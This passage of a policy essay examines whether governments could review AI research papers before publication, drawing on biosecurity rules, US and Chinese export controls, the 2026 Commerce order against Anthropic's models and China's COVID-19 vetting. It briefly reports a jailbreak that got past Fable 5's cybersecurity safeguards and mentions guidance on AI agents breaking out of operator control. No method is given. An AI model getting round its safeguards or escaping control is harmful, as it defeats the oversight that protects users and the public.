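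Grinbaum and Adomaitis anticipate part of this objection. They accept that harmful biological agents usually exist in nature and AI systems do not, but reply that Fouchier and Kawaoka's viruses did not exist in nature either. That is true, though both researchers started with a virus already known to be dangerous, so reviewers could use its name to identify which research to examine.

The 2017 rules are a better model for AI because they needed no list. Officials judged whether the result would spread widely and make many people seriously ill. Doctors know roughly what that means from centuries of epidemics, but nobody has comparable experience of when an AI system becomes catastrophic. Without a list, officials also found only four projects in seven years.

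A few parts of AI research might have an equivalent to the listed biological agents. Methods for training one model across many scattered sites are easy to recognise from a paper's summary, which is perhaps why both versions of MIRI's draft name them. Officials could also list training runs above a certain size, but a run on the university group's eight chips would fall far below any such threshold.

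A grant for AI research could include a numerical limit like the one in the Wuhan grant. Authors would have to stop and consult the funder if a method cut computation by more than, say, a factor of five, or if its advantage kept growing in larger tests. The halving paper would not trigger this rule, but a new Transformer might. Authors could measure this themselves, without predicting what others will do with the method. However, the rule could miss an advantage like the Transformer's, which may show only in runs that no university can afford.

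Review at the funding stage can miss AI methods that researchers think of after their grant is approved. A virologist who wants to alter H5N1 has to plan the experiment, book a secure laboratory and describe the work to a funder. A university AI group may think of a method two years into a broad grant on "efficient language models" and try it the same week. The funder could not have reviewed the method when it approved the project, just as the NSA could not have foreseen RSA when it passed the proposal that led Rivest to it. American policies try to cover surprises by asking biologists to report unexpected results, but this again moves review close to the manuscript stage.

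### Private money

The White House recognised in 2017 that its rules did not cover privately funded experiments, and called for ways to oversee all relevant research. Congress could have extended oversight in 2022, when it passed the first law to mention enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential, but that law again covered only federally funded work. The executive order of May 2025 called for a plan to address research without federal funding.

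The select-agent law already applies to everyone, and Epstein suggests that the health secretary could add enhanced pathogens to its list by describing their properties instead of naming them. Certain experiments would then need official approval regardless of who paid for them. He concedes that a court might find such a description too vague, since due process requires that researchers be able to tell what the law forbids.

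Review tied to federal grants misses privately funded work. This is less of a problem in pathogen research, where the government pays for much of the work, than in AI, where most of the important research falls outside such review. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the leading AI developers rely mainly on private money, so the threat of losing a grant means little to them. The Transformer came from Google and the Chinchilla result from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, so neither would have gone through federal grant review. The halving paper would have, but only if the university group had federal money. A university or a donor could also pay for eight H100s, which cost about $250,000.

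A funding rule for AI would apply mostly to the researchers with the fewest chips. It would also give them a reason to leave for industry. Sutton, a bird flu specialist, had few places to go when the government paused his field, but an AI researcher whose grant required a review could take the same idea to a company with thousands of chips to test it on and no obligation to publish the result.

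## Export controls on technical knowledge and AI models

Export controls bind private companies as well as universities, so they apply to AI developers that grant conditions don't cover. American export law also covers knowledge shared within the United States, so an engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague there may have exported it. But the same law exempts anything the engineer publishes for everyone to read. This makes export controls an awkward tool for holding back papers, and so far the US government has used them on AI chips and models instead.

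### Two sets of rules

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on a government list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods (commercial products with military uses) and a great deal of ordinary trade. Advanced AI chips fall under the EAR.

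ITAR controls "technical data", such as the information needed to design, build or repair a listed weapon. The EAR equivalent is "technology", the information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Technology without its own entry on the Commerce Department's list usually needs no licence, except for embargoed countries and certain banned recipients or uses. Wilful violations of either set of rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

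A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign, but a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa does, so a professor may need a licence to show her something that a US classmate can read freely. ITAR is stricter and counts every citizenship the person has ever held.

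### Why published research is exempt

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was building weapons with Western technology, some of it taken from open science. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew about a hundred of them, although none was classified. A National Academy of Sciences panel was already studying the problem under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared that September.

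The Corson panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology but that very little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication. It recommended leaving most university research alone and classifying whatever had to stay secret. It would have allowed a middle course only for research that met four conditions:

- The field is moving fast, and little time passes between basic science and its application.
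- The research has identifiable military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Passing it on would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For this grey area the panel suggested a mild form of prepublication review. Researchers on certain federal contracts would send a manuscript to the funding agency when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

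The university group's halving method easily meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but not the fourth, since groups in many countries could find the same method. The panel would have let the group publish.

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary work. It states that such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should use classification when security requires control. Agencies may not restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research except as US statutes provide. A grant rule that let an agency vet AI papers would therefore conflict with the directive. Congress could override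 the directive with a statute, and a president could withdraw it.

Both sets of export rules contain similar exclusions. Under the EAR, information counts as published, and is therefore not controlled, once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. An American author in Fouchier's position would not have needed the licence that the Dutch government demanded for his bird flu paper.

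A separate exclusion covers fundamental research before publication. Technology that arises during such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. Since 2016 this exclusion has applied to company researchers as well as academics, while the ITAR exclusion is still limited to American universities and similar institutions.

The Commerce Department can make exceptions to the rule that published information is exempt from its export controls. In December 1996 it made one for encryption software, and Bernstein and Junger, who were already suing over the older State Department rules, challenged that too. In 2020 it added another for files that a 3D printer could use to make the main parts of a gun. Officials could write a similar exception for AI training code or model weights, and would probably face similar lawsuits.

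### The halving method under the rules

Suppose one of the group's authors is a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa, and a cloud company offers to pay for the chips.

ITAR would not apply to the method, because making language models cheaper to train does not help with any particular weapon. If the Air Force paid the group to adapt the method to a missile's guidance system, the results might become technical data, and the student would then have to leave the project.

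Next, the university would check whether this is fundamental research. If the group plans to publish and nobody has the right to stop it, the method is outside the EAR and the student can see everything from the first day. The cloud company's contract could change that if it lets the company block publication.

| What the contract or the group decides | Does the method stay excluded from the EAR? |
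|---|---|
| The company may delay the paper briefly to file for a patent | Yes |
| The company may remove confidential information that it supplied | Yes |
| The company may forbid publication of the results | No |
| The group publishes the method but keeps its training code secret | The method does, the code does not |

In the third row, the group loses its exclusion when it signs a contract that limits publication, even if the company never uses its veto.

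Losing the exclusion does not by itself mean a licence is required. The Commerce Department's list has no entry for general training methods, so the student could still work on the project. But if officials added an entry that required a licence for China, the group would have to get one before showing the student the results of her own project.

A law requiring government approval of AI papers could remove the fundamental research exclusion, as a company's veto can, because researchers would not be free to publish until the government answered. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion survives, because the EAR refer to restrictions that researchers have "accepted" and a restriction imposed by law is not accepted. The exclusion also returns when the restrictions end. Even so, a cautious university might keep foreign students away from the work while it waited for approval, unless the new law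 expressly protected them.

In 2008, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of violating the Arms Export Control Act. He had worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma, and he gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to its data despite the project's restrictions on foreign access. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

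The exclusions give the government more legal power over training methods that AI companies keep as trade secrets than over those they publish, because publishing a method removes it from the EAR. A company that shares a secret method with a foreign employee makes a deemed export, though at present such exports seldom need a licence.

### How a control on hacking tools caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software" to their common list, after journalists and activists had shown that repressive governments were buying European spyware. The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections in order to take data or run outside instructions. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion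 software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so that nobody would need a licence for having an infected laptop.

In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. Security researchers pointed out that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually proves it is real by writing code that exploits it, then sends the code and an explanation to the program's maker. A researcher reporting a flaw to a maker in France might have needed an export licence. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, and worried that its own engineers in different countries might need them to discuss a bug.

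Because export controls did not cover published information, a researcher could legally post the full details of an attack online, where criminals would find them, but might need a licence to disclose them only to the company that could fix the flaw.

BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and abandoned the draft. The United States took the issue back to the Wassenaar members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. BIS's new rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. It lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence. Exporters still need one to send the tools to government users in certain countries, or if they know that the recipient plans to break into systems without permission.

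The later rule works better because officials can ask who is receiving a tool and why, which a manuscript reviewer cannot do because a published method goes to every reader. Security companies also told the drafters what they had got wrong. If an office confidentially blocked an AI group's paper, the group might be unable to explain in public the harm this caused without disclosing the method.

### The control on model weights

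In a November 2018 notice, BIS considered controlling AI, including neural networks and deep learning, along with other "emerging technologies". The control it introduced in January 2020 was much narrower, requiring licences for one kind of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images.

The next attempt targeted the most powerful models. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule that mainly restricted chips but also created the first export control on model weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), anyone exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need a licence, and officials would refuse applications by default. Companies could still send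 weights to most users in 18 allied countries. The rule also covered some models trained abroad with American technology.

The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule exempted open weights. It also exempted the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. If any developer released a stronger open model, the closed models less powerful than it would become exempt too. The drafters seem to have accepted that keeping a model secret is pointless once people can download a better one.

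The control did not apply to papers or training methods, although a method could weaken it. A company with the halving method could use 10²⁶ operations, just within the limit, to train a model that previously needed 2 × 10²⁶, and then export the weights without a licence. The university group would not have come near the threshold, because its eight H100 chips would need about 400 years to do 10²⁶ operations.

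Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the licence requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new chip rule, effective November 19, 2026, removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

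### The order to Anthropic

By then the government had tried to restrict two models without a general rule. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which is based on its more powerful model Mythos 5 but has safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity work. Officials learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past those safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

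According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone.

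*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's objections. Anthropic said the jailbreak unlocked the restricted abilities in only one specific instance, and that people could probably use it to get similar help from rival models still on sale. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing in February to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

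On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether, according to a legal overview on Mondaq (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. A later news digest on Mondaq reports that Fable 5 returned to broader use, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved cybersecurity work. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship information.

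The order showed how quickly the government can act against a single company, though it did not restrict any paper or mention training methods. Just Security explains that Commerce can privately "inform" a company that a certain transaction needs a licence, and that it regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce does not have to announce these letters publicly. Officials could send one about a secret training method, and the company would have to stop foreign employees from learning it. If the company had decided to publish the method instead, the exclusions would make it harder for officials to restrict it.

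Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal and factual basis for the order. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

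### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, a section of the EAR, covers military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the first was an odd choice because the order applied to all foreigners and the letter identified no military-intelligence use.

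The essay's main objection is that a deemed export requires a release of technology. Fable users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights, source code or design. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The EAR also exclude object code from deemed exports, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

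The government's best reply is that someone can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. The object-code example weakens the argument, because a determined person could also recover the protected knowledge from object code, yet the rules do not treat handing over the code as a release.

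Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, that individual answers might count as technology. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for making a controlled component, the user would get the same information as from the engineer in Ohio. This theory would fit a rule about dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

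Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the controls in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not a release and that the law protects the free flow of informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on these arguments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a new chip rule on November 15 that departs from this advice. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit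 is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, by a conversion the White House used in 2025. With a published halving method, those chips would do the work of about 1,500.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a bill to give it the power to restrict this access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### Vetting models before release

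The executive order that set up the government's voluntary testing of models came ten days before Lutnick's letter and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Companies may doubt how voluntary the testing is. Anthropic had given the government early access to its model and still received the letter. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

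The White House finished its confidential testing framework in August. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports one leaked detail, that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Sources told The Daily Signal that officials might add them later (*SCOOP*, 2026). For now, the government asks to see only the models that a company could withdraw after release. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether companies may also share theirs with foreign governments.

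The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would make testing compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about how they trained them. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

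The bill would give officials some knowledge of training methods, but it would not restrict papers about them. Its rule on missed deadlines would suit manuscript review, because an office could not block a paper by failing to act in time. MIRI's Article VIII does not protect papers from being blocked this way.

The only measure that stopped publication in 2026 applied to the government's own staff. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and used to publish reports on their abilities. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing the reports while the government implemented the executive order, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down an announcement that it would work with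 Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The centre has since taken a new name and published other material. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance the centre wrote with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency on responding when AI agents break out of their operators' controls. It is unclear whether the centre may publish assessments of particular models again. Officials needed no court order to stop it from publishing, since an agency has no free-speech rights against the government it belongs to. Outside researchers have lost a source of independent test results that an office judging AI papers would also want.

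### What enforcement did to researchers

Nobody seems to have measured how deemed-export rules alone affect science. The closest evidence concerns the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Many of its cases against academics involved undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding rather than export law, so the evidence mainly shows how researchers respond when they think the government suspects people like them.

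*MIT Technology Review* reviewed 77 China Initiative cases in 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was acquitted after a trial and more than a year under house arrest.

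Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the survey at the height of the prosecutions, so frightened people were probably more likely to answer. Xie's team also used the addresses on scientists' papers to track their moves. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, but the rise had begun well before the programme, and Chinese universities were recruiting heavily throughout.

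Ruixue Jia and colleagues made a better comparison in a study of more than 100,000 American life scientists around 2018, when the NIH began investigating grant holders' foreign ties. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially after adjusting for citations to their papers. The gap was larger in fields with more American–Chinese collaboration. The pandemic also disrupted contact with China more than with most countries, so the investigations may not account for the whole gap.

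Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who used to work with Americans published less influential papers after the programme began, and that the decline was largest among the most productive. An official who wants to slow Chinese science could count that as a success. Together with Jia's results, the finding suggests that the programme harmed research in both countries.

AI research in the United States is unusually exposed to rules of this kind. Among researchers at American institutions who had papers at a leading AI conference, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States, according to a 2024 count by MacroPolo, a think tank. Citizens and permanent residents among them would be exempt from a deemed-export rule on training methods. The rest would need licences to do their jobs, and a company could avoid the paperwork by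 leaving them off its most important projects. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had a similar effect for 18 days, barring non-citizen staff from using the company's own models.

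## China, its vetted COVID-19 papers and its openly published AI methods

In the spring of 2020, Chinese scientists needed official permission to publish on the origin of COVID-19, whoever employed them or paid for the work. The Chinese government has mostly left AI researchers free to publish, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have described their training methods in detail. This openness is a problem for any other country that reviews its own AI papers, because its researchers could still read the Chinese ones.

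### The instructions of 2020

Officials introduced the COVID-19 rules in stages without announcing them. On February 24 the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) required its laboratories to get approval before publishing. On March 3 the State Council, China's cabinet, put all COVID-19 publication under a special task force. Associated Press' *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins*, based partly on leaked government documents, reports that the order applied to universities, companies and medical and research institutions. Anyone who published without permission and caused "serious adverse social impact" would be held accountable.

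The Ministry of Education then sent universities its own notices. Silver and Cyranoski (2020), in *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research*, a news article in *Nature*, describe one dated March 10 that covered results on the virus's origin, its transmission, treatments and vaccines. A second, dated April 7, set stricter rules for papers on the origin. CNN's *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research* lists the steps:

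1. The university's academic committee reviewed the paper.
2. The university sent it to the ministry's science and technology department.
3. The department forwarded it to the State Council task force.
4. The authors could submit it to a journal once the university had heard back from the task force.

Other COVID-19 papers needed only the committee's approval, but the committee had to consider both each paper's academic value and whether the timing was right. The April notice also covered preprint servers and blogs, so authors could not avoid review by publishing outside journals.

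A ministry employee confirmed to CNN that the department had issued the directive and said it was an internal document. Fudan University in Shanghai took its copy offline within hours. Jung (2020) reports in *China censors research on coronavirus origins* that the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan, in its own notice, named a different authority, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and told reviewers to focus on whether papers were authentic.

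Some scientists welcomed the rules because poor studies had spread widely, including one in January that named snakes as the virus's host on thin evidence. Alice Hughes, a conservation biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Silver and Cyranoski that the science ministry had approved one of her papers within 72 hours. But the rules were secret, and a researcher studying the virus's origins in Guangzhou said nobody had told him that he needed approval.

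### Which papers it stopped

The best-documented withdrawal came before the March order. In February 2020 a team of American and Chinese scientists released data on how fast the virus was spreading and who was dying, according to The Japan Times' *Chinese censorship is quietly rewriting the COVID-19 story* (2023). They withdrew the paper within days. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *How China Censored Research About Covid-19*, found that Chinese health officials had ordered the withdrawal and that faulty research was not the reason.

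The Times reviewed more than a dozen retracted papers from China. Many concerned early cases, conditions for medical workers or the spread of the virus. Some retraction notices gave odd reasons, such as "our data is not perfect enough". Another paper, published in March 2020, used samples that its authors dated to mid-December 2019, before the government had acted. Two months later the journal changed the date to January, and a third version gave December 30 to January 1. According to ThePrint's *‘There was so much covered up’*, the Times investigation found that the education ministry threatened to punish universities that did not submit research topics for approval.

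Some results also appear to have gone unpublished. Liu Jun of the China CDC returned to the Wuhan seafood market nearly 20 times and collected about 2,000 samples, but by December 2020 the government had released no findings from them. Foreign scientists first saw some genetic sequences from the market's January 2020 samples about three years after they were taken. The sequences placed raccoon dogs, a possible host of the virus, in the same spots as its genetic material.

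Nobody outside the government knows how many manuscripts the task force rejected or how long it usually took. Associated Press reports that publication "slowed to a trickle" after the secret orders but gives no count. Zhang Yongzhen, a leading virologist with a government grant, denied knowing of any special restrictions and said his team had looked for the virus's source without finding it. Some suspicious cases may have innocent explanations. Retraction Watch's *Study claiming broader spread of aerosolized coronavirus is retracted* (2020) describes a study of infections on a bus that a Chinese journal withdrew without explanation, and nothing public links the retraction to the vetting. Researchers had some early Wuhan sequences removed from an American database in June 2020, but they told the agency that runs it that they were updating the sequences, according to The New York Times (2021).

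The motive is also disputed. Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Strict Curbs on Coronavirus Research* reports that the April directive followed a meeting of the task force's public opinion management team. A wish to stop bad science would explain the checks on authenticity, but not that team's involvement. The government could have wanted both to stop bad science and to manage public opinion, and a researcher whose paper was rejected could not tell which motive applied. An office that reviewed AI papers in secret could also hide a political decision behind a safety reason, for example if a paper embarrassed a national champion.

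The Chinese rules worked partly because the government controlled the evidence. Foreign scientists could not swab the Wuhan market themselves, so they had to wait. But they could keep a paper once it was published, and copies of the withdrawn February study are still online. No government could control the evidence for the university group's halving method in that way.

### Chinese limits on disclosing AI technology

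China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The government added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they feared the researchers would reveal confidential information.

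The government became more worried about open releases in 2026. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss new limits on exports, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* a concern that research papers and open releases could expose technical secrets. Officials were considering a stricter review that could make companies postpone a release or keep foreign users out. This would have been similar to prepublication review, but for models rather than manuscripts.

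The draft that followed on October 16 was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, six of them prohibited and 17 needing a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, explains that a large model's core technology could come under control in any of three ways:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American rule on model weights that never took effect.
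- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It meets a test for being among the world's leading models.

Core technology includes a model's weights, source code and architecture, as well as the methods for training it and running it faster. A separate entry covers models trained on data that the government considers important to national security, even if the data never leaves China.

Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites and apps. The Commerce Ministry said the rules would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

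China's draft export controls would not cover technology already public through academic papers or open-source releases, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). If the university group worked in Shanghai, its eight-chip experiments would be far below the thresholds, and it could apparently publish as before. The developer of a 2-trillion-parameter model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, would need a licence to sell the same method privately to a foreign company if the method were part of the model's core technology. Publishing the method would remove the control, as it does under American export law.

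The treatment of first releases is less settled. The exemption covers technology that is already public, while new open-source releases would get automatic licences. One part of the package has been binding since October 16 and requires companies to register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. Officials learn through registration what is about to leave the country, but registration does not by itself let them refuse. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the range of activities companies must register is still unclear.

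In early December the rest of the draft was still a proposal. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads it as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

The closest real counterpart to the halving paper came from Moonshot in February 2025 and concerned the optimizer, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Most developers used an optimizer called AdamW. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, had published an alternative called Muon in late 2024. Muon adjusts each update to a block of parameters to have roughly equal strength in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate. Jordan had shown that it worked in small models.

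*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* explained how Moonshot made the Muon optimizer work in larger models. Its researchers added a step that slightly shrinks the parameters at each update, and rescaled the updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. They reported that Muon needed about 52 per cent of the training computation that AdamW needed to reach the same result. They released code and a trained model with the paper. In late 2025 PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, added Muon, with Moonshot's rescaling rule as an option.

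DeepSeek's R1 paper, from January 2025, showed how to train a model to reason through a problem before answering. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores them. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with each answer weighted by (r − m)/s, where r is its score and m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. Comparing answers with each other removes the need for a second model to predict the scores. In one experiment DeepSeek applied this method directly to a model, without examples of human reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

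DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or full training code. Within days of R1's release, the company Hugging Face began an open project to fill these gaps. In 2025, the French company Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia reported training reasoning models with DeepSeek's scoring method, which Mistral modified.

A January 2026 paper from DeepSeek and Peking University describes Engram, which stores common word sequences in a table so that the model can look them up instead of recomputing them. The table can sit in ordinary computer memory, which matters to Chinese developers because American export rules restrict the fast memory used with AI chips.

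The largest American companies describe few of their methods, so it is harder to know what they have taken from this work. Huang and Li report that Western laboratories have adopted Chinese techniques that use computing power more efficiently, but name none. The published cases show that a useful Chinese method can reach American developers within months.

### Would review in one country only move publication abroad?

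Critics of national review expect the papers it blocks to appear elsewhere, and the case of Muon partly supports them. If an American office had held up a paper like Moonshot's, American readers could still have downloaded the Chinese one. But Moonshot was building on an American post less than three months old. If a reviewer had stopped that post, the Chinese paper might have come later or not at all. The next method like Muon might start in China, however.

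Reasoning models offer a natural test of how long withholding a method delays other developers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. This had much the same effect on other developers as a review office blocking the paper. DeepSeek published R1 about four months later. The test is imperfect because nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the two methods are. Rivals had also learned from o1 that reasoning models worked, which they would not have learned if an office had blocked the paper before anybody built a product with the method.

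Open models in general also catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. Neither figure measures how long a method stays secret, because developers with fewer chips can know a method and still need months to use it. Some also improve their models by training on the answers of a rival's model, which no manuscript review would prevent.

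Supporters of review reply that a delay can be useful even if the method eventually comes out. If methods improve 3× a year, a three-month delay is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in computation, and at 10× a year, about 1.8. For the halving paper, this hardly seems worthwhile. The delay would also mainly affect readers who depend on published work, while the company or government holding the method could keep using it. Even for a rare advance like the Transformer, evidence from R1 suggests that governments should plan on a delay of months rather than the two years they might want for setting up chip monitoring.

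Governments could also agree on joint rules, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. China has shown that it can impose review quickly, going from the first China CDC notice to nationwide vetting in little over a week. Beijing used to see the spread of open models as a form of soft power, but it has a growing reason to impose review because the companies that make them have been catching up with American rivals and have more secrets to lose.

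Anyone can partly check compliance with a joint publication ban by reading preprint servers. If Chinese or American institutions kept posting papers on a forbidden subject, the other side would know. A lack of papers would prove much less, because a country could stop publishing and keep using the methods in its own laboratories. It would then be complying with the ban while its rivals learned less about its progress.

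Each partner in an AI agreement would also have to trust the other's reviewers, and China's COVID-19 vetting gives reasons for caution. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins* reports that some scientists who published on the virus got into trouble with the authorities, and that others could not travel abroad. Chinese officials could use the same powers against a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, and foreign governments might never hear of the flaw.

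An agreement between China and the United States would also not cover other countries. It would not have stopped Mistral, in Paris, from publishing its version of DeepSeek's method.

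## What the leading AI companies no longer publish

American companies used to publish as freely as DeepSeek and Moonshot do now. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published a paper describing the Transformer, and within a few years Google's competitors were building products on it. The largest American developers now keep most of their training methods to themselves, although no government told them to. An office that reviewed AI papers today would see much less of the most advanced research than it would have in 2017.

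### GPT-2, the model released in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write several coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the trained model, its dataset and the training code because people might use such a system to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a technical paper and a small version of the model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size.

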